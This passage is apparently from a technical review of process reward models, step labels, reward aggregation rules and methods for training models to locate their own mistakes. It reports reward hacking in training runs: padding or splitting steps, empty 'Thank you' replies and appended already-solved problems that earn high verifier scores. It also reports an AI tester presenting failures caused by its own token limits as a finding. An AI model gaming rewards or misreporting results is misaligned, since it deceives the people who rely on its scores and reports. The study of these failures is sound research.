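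Strong recent models make this kind of mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Every number in such a report could be accurate and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion depends on the models having had enough tokens to answer. GPT-6 Astra had set the limit itself, so it had the information to question that assumption.

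Some newer scoring methods do treat errors unequally. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) weights errors by where they fall in the chain, on the grounds that early mistakes often spread. But position is only a rough guide to importance. In the outage explanation, a wrong version number at the start would count as an early error although nothing depends on it, while a false "nothing else changed", which the conclusion depends on, would come later.

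None of these benchmarks measures whether an identified flaw changes the conclusion. To build such a test, researchers could take the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step, correct only that step and whatever relies on it, and record whether the conclusion still follows. A checker would then have to find the error and predict whether correcting it changes the conclusion. The solutions that reach a right answer despite a wrong step would be especially useful, because a model could not do well on them by assuming that every error changes the conclusion.

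## How do process reward models treat the weakest step?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and many systems then rate the whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. In training, this rule is much safer than summing the scores, which rewards a model for adding unnecessary steps. For choosing among finished solutions, it works about as well as averaging the scores. In both uses, the lowest-scoring step is the one the PRM rates least plausible, whether or not the conclusion depends on it.

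### Where the step labels come from

A typical PRM is a language model with a small classifier in place of the last layer, which normally predicts the next word. The classifier turns the model's activations at the end of each step into a score. Training it requires many solutions in which each step has a label.

The most widely used labels came from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers mark the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral labels let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. The labelers produced 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In *VersaPRM* (2025), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that these labels are right for about 80% of solutions.

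Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced automatic ones:

1. Cut a solution off after a step.
2. Have a model finish it several times.
3. Compare the final answers with the known one, and label the step by how often they match.

Some developers turn a step's success rate into a yes-or-no label. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead uses the rate as the training target, so a step with a rate near 0.5 has a weaker effect on the PRM than one near 0 or 1.

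Finishing the solution from every step takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes using binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. If continuations from the middle of the solution still reach the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution needs about four checks instead of 16.

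The automatic labels were good enough to be useful. Training the small model Mistral-7B with *Math-Shepherd* scores as rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school arithmetic and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Using the PRM to choose among several of the trained model's answers raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%.

### What continuation labels measure

The label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. The difference between two neighboring labels is the advantage of the step between them, where the reward is for reaching the correct answer. The labels therefore measure how a step affects the chance that the model writing the continuations will succeed, and don't directly measure whether the step is right.

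A wrong step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it, as Jia and Mu's small model did after most planted errors. If the hard part of the problem is still ahead and the model usually fails there, even a correct step gets a bad label. Both labels would change with a stronger model.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution with an error that continuation labels would probably miss. The problem asks for the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The third step uses 7, 2, 2 and 3, although the integers have to be distinct. Those numbers add up to 14, as do the correct ones, 3, 4 and 7. Almost any continuation would add the numbers and reach the right answer, so the faulty step would look correct.

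In the outage explanation, the step "nothing else changed" could likewise be false and still get a good label, as long as the update caused the outage and continuations kept reaching that conclusion.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared continuation labels with labels from a judge model on 860,000 solutions. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the solutions. A PRM trained on only those solutions located errors significantly better than one trained on all the continuation labels. The choice of labels made little difference when the PRMs had to pick the best of several solutions, suggesting that a PRM can pick a good solution without knowing where the others went wrong.

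### PRMs that write out a judgment

Some newer PRMs write a judgment in words before they score a step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained PRMs of this kind without human labels or known answers. They had Qwen3-32B check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. In a sample of 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

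They then trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter PRM, one that gives only verdicts and one that writes its reasons first. The verdict-only version did slightly better on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, scoring 67.5 against 65.7. But the version that writes its reasons was better for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests with that PRM and 44.1% with the verdict-only one. Training with rewards for correct final answers gave 43.9%. A PRM that is better at finding first errors therefore doesn't necessarily provide a better training signal.

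The reward in those runs was the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The result supports checking each step before giving a verdict, but it provides little evidence about rewarding individual steps.

Most of this work is on mathematics, and the resulting PRMs don't transfer well to other subjects. Zeng and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each of a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Weighting the solutions' votes by a strong mathematics PRM's scores raised accuracy by 4.8 points in mathematics, but by less than half a point in law, history and philosophy. A PRM trained on many subjects raised accuracy in law by 7.9%. A PRM trained only on mathematics probably wouldn't score the outage explanation accurately.

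### From step scores to one score

To compare solutions, a system has to turn each solution's step scores into a single number, usually their product, their minimum, their mean or the score of the last step. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest number.

These rules can give different results. Suppose solution A has four steps that score 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95, and solution B has eight steps that each score 0.80.

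| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.34 | 0.17 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.80 | A |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |

The minimum ranks B higher because it doesn't account for the number of steps, so eight moderately doubtful steps lower the score no more than one does. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right, and A is more likely to be right than B.

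A's doubtful step barely lowers the mean, and would lower it even less if A were longer. The last score is a sensible summary only if each PRM score covers the whole solution up to that step. In that case A's scores are inconsistent, because a solution that has probably gone wrong by step 3 can't be almost certainly right at step 4.

### Rewarding only the worst step

The choice of rule matters more in training, because the model will learn whatever raises its reward. Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones, and a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9. The sum is 1.9, the mean is about 0.48 and the minimum is −0.8. If the model pads the solution with two easy steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 3.7 and the mean to about 0.62, but the minimum stays at −0.8.

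Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE around the minimum. Reinforcement learning gives each step a return, which is normally the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. In PURE, if *w* is the worst step of a solution with *n* steps and *r* stands for a step's score, then:

- return of step *t* = min(*r*ₜ, …, *r*ₙ), if *t* is *w* or earlier
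- return of step *t* = 0, if *t* is later than *w*

For the four-step solution, the two methods give these returns:

| Step | Score | Return when scores are summed | Return in PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With summing, even the bad step has a positive return, because an easy step follows it. In PURE, the bad step and the two good steps before it all have a return of −0.8. Cheng and colleagues justify penalizing the earlier steps by arguing that they led the model to write the bad one, but an earlier step may not have had that effect. Rewards for final answers are no more precise, since they penalize every step of a solution whose answer is wrong.

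In practice, Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores and leave the rest of the training code alone:

new score of step *i* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*)

The sum runs over all the steps. At the setting they used, *T* = 0.1, the worst step in the example keeps a score of almost exactly −0.8, and the other scores shrink to almost zero. Adding up the new scores gives the returns in the last column.

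They trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human labels and used it to train three base models on about 8,000 competition problems. In a mixed version, the models also received rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. These are average accuracies on five mathematics tests:

| Base model | Before training | Answer rewards only | PURE, PRM only | PURE, PRM and some answers |
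|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When Cheng and colleagues summed the PRM's scores instead of taking the minimum, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30%, well below its starting average. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The PRM runs also reached the same accuracy as runs with answer rewards in about 30% as many updates.

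The evidence that PURE beats answer rewards is weaker. With the PRM alone, PURE scored within two points of answer rewards on every base model. The mixed version's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one 40-problem contest, where it scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60%. On the other four tests, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, which makes runs that later collapse look better than they are.

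### How models exploit step scores

Padding was the first exploit to appear. When the reward summed the step scores, the models learned to write general planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. Rahman and colleagues saw a related exploit when they based 40% of the reward on the share of steps the PRM approved. Their models split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three good steps out of four has a share of 75%, but splitting the three good steps into nine raises the share to 90%.

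When formulas penalized extra steps, models in both studies learned the opposite exploit of putting the whole solution into a single step. A PRM then has only one score to give, which defeats its purpose.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, using the lowest step score as the reward delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. After about 270 updates with PRM rewards alone, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores each step without access to what follows. Taking the minimum can't penalize these replies, because a reply that makes no claims has no bad step. The same exploitation occurred in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems stopped it.

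Models can also exploit PRMs that write out their judgments. Rahman and colleagues' models learned to end a solution with an unrelated problem they had already solved. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. Strict formatting rules, such as allowing only one final answer, fixed this.

Answer checks can fail as well. In one mixed run with doubled PRM scores, long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365.

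### Learning step scores from final answers

Jia and colleagues tried to train a PRM without step labels, using only whether each solution's final answer was right. This makes it hard to decide which steps to blame for a wrong answer. One existing approach blames every step equally, and another uses continuations. Jia and colleagues instead assume that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link, so it is correct only if every step is.

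After each step, the PRM estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training pools these estimates into one error probability for the whole solution and compares it with the outcome. If the pooled probability is low but the answer was wrong, training adjusts the PRM to raise that probability.

Pooling the error estimates by taking the largest, which judges a solution by its worst step, failed in early tests. Because the PRM has read the whole solution by the last step, it learned to predict the outcome there and ignore every earlier point. On wrong solutions, its error estimates stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply. Its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed.

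Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favors high estimates without ignoring the rest:

- pooled probability = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ
- *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σ exp(*p*ⱼ/α)

Here *p*ₜ is the estimate after step *t*, and α controls how even the weights are. The formula approaches the maximum as α approaches zero and the plain mean as α grows.

Suppose a wrong solution has four steps and goes wrong at the second. A PRM that flags only the last step might give estimates of 0, 0, 0 and 1, while one that catches the error when it occurs gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. The maximum is 1 for both, so training on the maximum doesn't favor the second PRM. With α = 1, the weighted average is 0.48 for the first and 0.89 for the second, so training on the average favors catching the error early. Flagging the first step too would raise the average further, but similar first steps also appear in solutions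 with right answers, where flagging them is penalized.

Jia and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about how often sound steps appear in wrong solutions, the true labels are the only ones that minimize the expected loss. The proof requires α to be small enough, but they don't specify how small. For the main experiments they chose α = 1 because it gave the best results on one of the four parts of ProcessBench.

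They trained PRMs on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions and threw away the step labels. These are average ProcessBench scores for PRMs built on two base models:

| Training method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, final answers only | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Ranking of steps, with estimated first errors (PQM) | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Equal credit, final answers only (ImplicitPRM) | 30.9 | 32.5 |
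| *Math-Shepherd* continuation labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |

The method beat its rivals on average, but its score of 40.2 is still low. Cheng and colleagues' PRM, which used human labels and a similar base model, scored 57.5. On the hardest part of the benchmark, the larger of Jia and colleagues' two PRMs located only 11% of the errors, and two rival methods scored higher.

Final answers are probably part of the problem, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. When Jia and colleagues trained a PRM based on Qwen3-4B on human labels that showed only whether a solution contained an error, it scored 64.3, close to one trained on the full step labels. The score fell by only about two points when they replaced 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones labeled as sound. Labels based on final answers may be far noisier than that on hard problems, since more than half of the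 solutions with right answers in the hardest part of ProcessBench contained a wrong step.

The PRM did catch the faulty step in the problem about 84. Its error estimate was 0.18 after the first step, 0.03 after the second and 0.84 after the third, where the repeated 2 appears, even though the final answer is right.

Jia and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on 500 competition problems, with three models each writing 8, 32 or 64 solutions per problem. Their PRM chose a correct solution 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next best PRM and 50.2% for a simple majority vote. With the strongest of the three models and 64 solutions, their PRM beat voting by only 0.8 points, or four problems. Despite the paper's title, they multiplied the step scores in this test instead of taking the lowest, so the results aren't evidence for choosing solutions by their lowest step score.

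### Is the minimum the best rule?

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, compared four rules for combining step scores in best-of-N selection and found almost no difference between them. Across 54 combinations of PRM, training method and test, the mean averaged 47.45%, the minimum 47.34%, the product 47.01% and the maximum 45.88%. They still kept the minimum because it fits the principle that one error invalidates a proof. This kind of test barely distinguishes good rules from bad ones, since even the maximum, which should work badly because it judges a solution by its best step, scored less than two points below the mean.

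The mean also performed best when *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used PRM scores to decide which solutions to train on. The paper attributes this to the minimum being sensitive to a single badly scored step. That sensitivity is useful if the PRM is accurate. If its scores are noisy, the lowest one may only show where the PRM made its worst mistake, and a long solution has more steps that it could score wrongly.

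*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023), an early training experiment, found that rewarding a model by the minimum or the mean of its step scores substantially lowered its accuracy, while the maximum worked best on school arithmetic. But the model had only 1.3 billion parameters and the PRM 300 million, so the results may reflect the PRM's weakness more than the choice of rule.

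The direction of a verifier's mistakes may matter more than the rule for combining its scores. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this in a setting where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. A small model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing some of ten facts about the request. The program found every smallest set of facts that was enough to determine the decision, and rewarded the model for citing such a set without irrelevant facts. This comes close to rewarding a model for naming what a conclusion logically depends on, although the conclusion is a policy's decision and the facts aren't steps in the model's own reasoning.

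The researchers trained the model with the exact reward and with several flawed verifiers, and tracked the true reward throughout. It started at 0.73. Where they ran the training twice, the table gives both results:

| Verifier | Direction of its mistakes | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are enough | Approval | 0.67, 0.64 |
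| Checks only that no needed fact is missing | Approval | 0.69 |
| Misreads 5% of the facts as cited or not cited | Rejection | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of them | Rejection | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Language model as judge | Rejection, slightly | 0.87 |

The model cited more and more facts to exploit both verifiers that leaned toward approval. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true reward fell to 0.67. The model didn't exploit the verifiers that leaned toward rejection, but they still did harm. Misreading 15% of the facts did about as much damage as the extra citations.

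For equal error in ranking explanations, approving verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as rejecting ones. In a repeat with different software, the ratio was 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5), so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. The verifier that checked only for sufficiency also did harm in all ten repeat runs, though usually much less than at first.

This suggests one reason the minimum works better than the sum in training. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, so a PRM used this way is biased toward rejection. It also suggests that continuation labels are a risky basis for rewards. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, a PRM that Jia and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels accepted 91% of sound solutions but located only 4% of the errors. The exploit that eventually defeated PURE also relied on mistaken approval, since the PRM gave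 high scores to replies with nothing in them.

### When the worst step doesn't matter

Using the minimum step score assumes that every step is necessary, but not every step in the outage explanation is. Suppose a PRM gives 0.97 to each of the two times, 0.85 to "nothing else changed", 0.95 to the list of changed files, and 0.60 to the release notes. The minimum is 0.60, which comes from the release notes, and the conclusion doesn't need them.

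The AND/OR tree for the outage would correct this. Either payments source is enough on its own, so that branch gets the higher of its two scores, 0.95. The lowest-scoring of the four branches is then "nothing else changed", at 0.85, and the owner should check that step. But a PRM produces only a list of scores, without the tree.

Reading from left to right makes it harder to tell which steps are load-bearing, because the steps that depend on them come later. Zhang and colleagues built a PRM that also reads the steps in reverse order, which raised its average ProcessBench score from 24.6 to 30.2. This suggests that later steps can help a PRM judge an earlier one, but the model was trained to judge whether each step was correct, not whether other steps relied on it.

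The same problem arises in proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true and the proof still holds. In one example, a step correctly states that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but it is labeled an error because the Lean translation names the relevant theorem in a form the software doesn't accept. A PRM trained on such labels could give its lowest score to a mathematically correct step.

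In a long reasoning trace, the lowest-scoring step may be a mistake that the model has already retracted. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted steps before scoring and representing the remaining steps as a graph of which conclusions depend on which. They describe this only as a possible extension and have not tested it.

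## Can models be trained to locate and repair their own decisive mistakes?

Small models improve when they train on mistakes they have located themselves, at least on problems whose answers a program can check. In the main experiment, models that restarted failed solutions from the step they identified as the mistake usually learned more than models that restarted from a random step. But in an audit of one model, about half of the restarts began after the mistake and so kept it. Most of these methods train a model to repair or avoid its mistakes, not to locate them. No one appears to have trained a model to identify the step its conclusion depends on and scored its choice against a measurement.

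### Restarting from the blamed step

Rewards for final answers penalize every step of a failed solution, while PURE blames the step that a PRM scores lowest. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, ask the model itself instead. Their method, which they developed at Meta, is called Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO). For each training problem it works as follows:

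1. The model writes solutions one step at a time until one of them ends in a wrong answer.
2. A program tells the model that this answer is wrong and asks for the number of the first wrong step.
3. The program cuts the solution just before that step and has the model continue from there four times.
4. It checks the four final answers and compares each continuation with the average of the four.
5. Training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely. It ignores the opening that they share.

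The model also trains in the ordinary way on four fresh solutions to the same problem. Samanta and colleagues tried using all eight attempts for restarts, but an even split between restarts and fresh solutions did best on most benchmarks.

The comparison in the fourth step uses this formula:

score = (reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four rewards

If one continuation in four is right, it scores about 1.7 and the others score about −0.6. If all four fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. At the start of a training run on coding problems, the four continuations had identical results 87.5% of the time. By the end, the share of successful continuations had risen from 3.9% to 12.5%, and identical results had fallen to 65.6%.

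SRPO does not separately reward the model's choice of step. It relies on whatever ability the model already has to locate mistakes, and trains the model on what to write next.

### What a perfect locator would save

The natural control for SRPO is to restart from a random step. Samanta and colleagues prove a theorem about how much better a perfect locator would do than random restarts. A point in a solution is improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least τ, and *p* is the share of the points a model reaches that are improvable. *H* is the number of steps in a solution, and *R* is the largest reward a step can earn.

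| | Samples needed, in proportion to | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 1/(τ²*p*²) | τ²*p*²/(8*HR*) |
| Perfect locator | 1/τ² | τ²*p*/(16*HR*) |

If one point in ten is improvable, a perfect locator needs a hundredth of the samples that random restarts need and guarantees five times the improvement. Random restarts use nine in ten samples at points where there is little to gain, which makes the average signal ten times weaker. Because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal's strength, detecting this weaker signal takes 100 times as many. The locator also allows larger updates to be made safely, because it changes the model's behavior only at improvable points.

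The theorem covers a single update by an idealized algorithm whose locator never makes a mistake. It also assumes that searching for improvable points takes little compute, which matters because the locator still has to examine about ten points to find each one.

The theorem and the method also use different criteria. A point is improvable if a different next step would raise the chance of success, which is a causal criterion close to what advantage measures. SRPO uses a logical criterion, prompting the model to find the first step it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps. The two will often pick out the same place in a failed solution, but they differ when a correct step commits the model to a method it can't carry through.

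### Ten benchmarks and a coding test

Samanta and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten for Qwen and on six for OLMo, against ordinary reinforcement learning, random restarts and three other methods. These are the accuracies on four of the benchmarks, averaged over three training runs:

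| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | Random restarts | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multi-step general knowledge | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen, common sense | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| OLMo, multi-step general knowledge | 55.0% | 62.0% | 68.1% | 66.6% |
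| OLMo, common sense | 72.2% | 72.3% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6% | 51.3% | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 54.5% |

For Qwen, random restarts produced most of the gain on three of these four benchmarks, so restarting itself accounted for much of the benefit. For OLMo, random restarts lowered scores on the same three benchmarks, while SRPO did not. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for Qwen's physics score under SRPO.

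The largest gains were in science, which is surprising because the training problems were all mathematics. On new olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after SRPO. Training on mathematics is very unlikely to have taught the model physics, so the science gains probably come from a change in how it works through a question or presents its answer.

The methods differed more clearly in the coding experiment. Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo on 383 programming problems, using some of each problem's tests for training and the rest for evaluation. SRPO ended with a higher pass rate than ordinary training and reached the same pass rates two to three times faster, while random restarts did about as well as ordinary training. But the model was evaluated on its training problems, so the experiment doesn't show that it got better at new ones. SRPO also took about 1.5 times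 as long as ordinary training for the same number of updates, because the continuations can't begin until the model has named a step.

### How often does the model blame the right step?

Samanta and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, mark the first wrong step in OLMo's failed programming solutions. About half of OLMo's restarts came at or before that step and so kept an error-free opening, while the rest kept the mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time after an error-free opening, compared with 16.3% after a flawed one.

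Keeping the mistake probably explains only part of this gap. A model may find its mistakes more easily on problems where they are also easier for it to repair, and restarting earlier leaves more of the solution open to change. Checking only that the kept steps are error-free is also a lenient test of locating errors, because a model that always restarted from the first step would pass every time. However, 98% of OLMo's replies were just a step number, so it might do better if it reasoned before choosing.

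An earlier study by largely the same team, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), tested more models. It gave eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters problems in mathematics, science and common sense, without any training. The share of restarts with error-free openings ranged from 36% to 90% and was generally higher for larger models. Continuations from error-free openings were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as other continuations. The reference for errors was a consensus of three Claude models, but all three agreed on only 68% of solutions.

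One of their examples shows why the exact location of the mistake matters. Qwen2.5-32B was solving for the distance between two parallel lines. Its first two steps were sound, but the third used a method that doesn't give the distance. The model first identified the fourth step as the mistake, restarted there with the faulty method still in place, and got another wrong answer. It then identified the third step, switched to a correct formula and got the right answer, 7.

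That paper's title credits structure, meaning that the models wrote in separate, numbered steps. When the models instead had to quote the faulty passage from unnumbered text, only 17% to 67% of restarts had error-free openings. Much of that difference arose because about 27% of the replies were unusable, typically when the program couldn't find the quotation in the solution. Among usable replies from the models with at least 14 billion parameters, 30% of the quotations and 25% of the step numbers pointed too late in the solution.

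In both papers' main experiments, the model was told its answer was wrong, which is a large hint. When the eight models had to judge their own solutions, they flagged 59% of the wrong ones and accepted 89% of the right ones. Six models then gained less than four percentage points from correcting themselves. The two gpt-oss models gained 16 and 22 points, but they had written their first solutions with their usual reasoning switched off. Rewriting the whole solution helped them almost as much, so the extra reasoning may have mattered more than finding the right step.

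### Writing the correction as well

On very hard problems, restarting a model just before its mistake may not help at all if the model can't produce a better step. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model's continuations were correct 0.0713% of the time when it continued from just after its first error, and 0.0726% of the time when it restarted from just before the error.

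In intervention training, the model compares its failed solution with a correct reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes one new step to replace it. After this correction, 1.56% of continuations succeeded, about 22 times as many as without it. The number of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 29 to 80.

Most of the improvement depended on the reference solution. Without it, the success rate was 0.171%, and the model solved 47 problems. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that revealed the final answer, but a correction can still reveal the key idea.

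Yang and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. First they fine-tuned it on 1,076 problems to reproduce the correct opening of its failed solution followed by the correction, then they used ordinary reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning leaves out everything after the correction. In a trial on 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202 at least once, while one trained on complete corrected solutions solved 111. The researchers had expected this because they thought copying a complete solution would limit what the model explores later.

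With intervention training, accuracy on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 23.5%, so the corrections added only about two points. Across all four test benchmarks, average accuracy was 34.9% with intervention training and 32.0% with reinforcement learning alone. The paper reports a larger gap, 33.7% to 28.3%, but those averages include the training problems.

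### Refusing a bad step before the model builds on it

SRPO and intervention training both start from a finished solution that failed. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Self-Step Rejection, that aims to stop a bad step before the model builds on it. The method adds a small set of trainable parameters, called the gate, to an otherwise unchanged model. The model writes each step with the gate off, then scores it with the gate on. If the score is too low, a program discards the step and the model tries again from the same place. The model gets up to eight tries at each step and 12 rejections per solution.

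The gate needs examples of bad steps, but measuring a single step's effect takes a lot of compute. In one trace by Qwen3-14B, the chance of reaching the right answer fell from 0.89 to 0.19, yet no individual step made a statistically clear difference. The average change per step was about 0.05, and detecting a change of that size would take about 1,600 continuations from before the step and another 1,600 from after it.

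Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each step with the start of the solution instead of with the previous step. They label a step "reject" if it is the first at which the chance of success has clearly fallen below a set share of its starting value, such as 70%. They label earlier steps "accept" if they are clearly above that threshold. They leave later steps unlabeled, because a later step's low chance of success may be due only to the earlier mistake. When they also labeled the later steps below the threshold "reject", Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%.

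The label can still mark the wrong step. Suppose the chance starts at 0.90, which sets the threshold at 0.63. If one step lowers the chance to 0.64 and the next lowers it to 0.62, the label goes to the second step even though the first caused nearly all of the drop.

The gate also trains on pairs of alternative steps from the same point, one acceptable and one not. Otherwise it could score well just by recognizing hard problems. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

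| Model | Single attempt | Random rejection | Self-Step Rejection | Majority vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

Self-Step Rejection generated 1.2 to 1.4 times as much text as a single attempt, while voting generated more than seven times as much. Rejecting steps at random helped only gpt-oss-20b, and helped it less than the gate did, so the gate must have learned something about which steps to reject.

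However, the gate learned to judge reasoning only coarsely. A step in these experiments can run to 2,048 tokens, enough for dozens of sentences, and steps shorter than about 1,000 tokens gave worse results. The gate can detect that a passage has gone wrong without identifying the premise at fault.

### Paying for an honest assessment

A mathematical proof may have no final answer for a program to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), trained a model to write proofs and then assess them. The assessment lists any problems and gives the proof a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. A separate verifier also scores the proof. Leaving aside a check on formatting, the reward is:

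reward = 0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × quality of the assessment

The assessment earns full marks only if its score matches the verifier's and the problems it lists are real. If a proof has a fatal gap, the model gets nothing for claiming a perfect score but up to 0.24 for describing the gap and giving itself 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and more still for fixing it.

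A verifier trained only to predict scores can reach the right score while listing flaws that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score. When DeepSeek used it to train the verifier, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Yang and colleagues point out that training the meta-verifier also requires supervision from people or a bigger model.

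The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. It wrote and checked many proofs for each problem, so this result doesn't show how much the reward for honest assessment contributed.

This design comes closer to identifying load-bearing steps than the benchmarks that ask for the first error, because its three-level score requires the model to judge whether a flaw invalidates the proof. But if the proof has no flaws, the model doesn't have to say what the proof depends on.

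### What a direct training signal would need

The owner of the shop needs to know what to check before anyone knows whether the explanation is wrong. A training signal for that skill would need three parts:

1. The model nominates a step before anyone has checked the explanation or told the model whether its conclusion is right.
2. An experimenter alters that step, and several others for comparison, and measures how much the conclusion changes each time.
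3. The nomination earns a score based on how its effect compares with the largest effect found.

In an invented example, the model concludes "the update" 95% of the time. Altering "nothing else changed" lowers that to 35%, altering the installation time lowers it to 55%, and altering the release notes lowers it to 94%, so the effects are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.01. Dividing each effect by the largest gives the model a score of 1 for nominating "nothing else changed", 0.67 for the installation time, and about 0.02 for the release notes.

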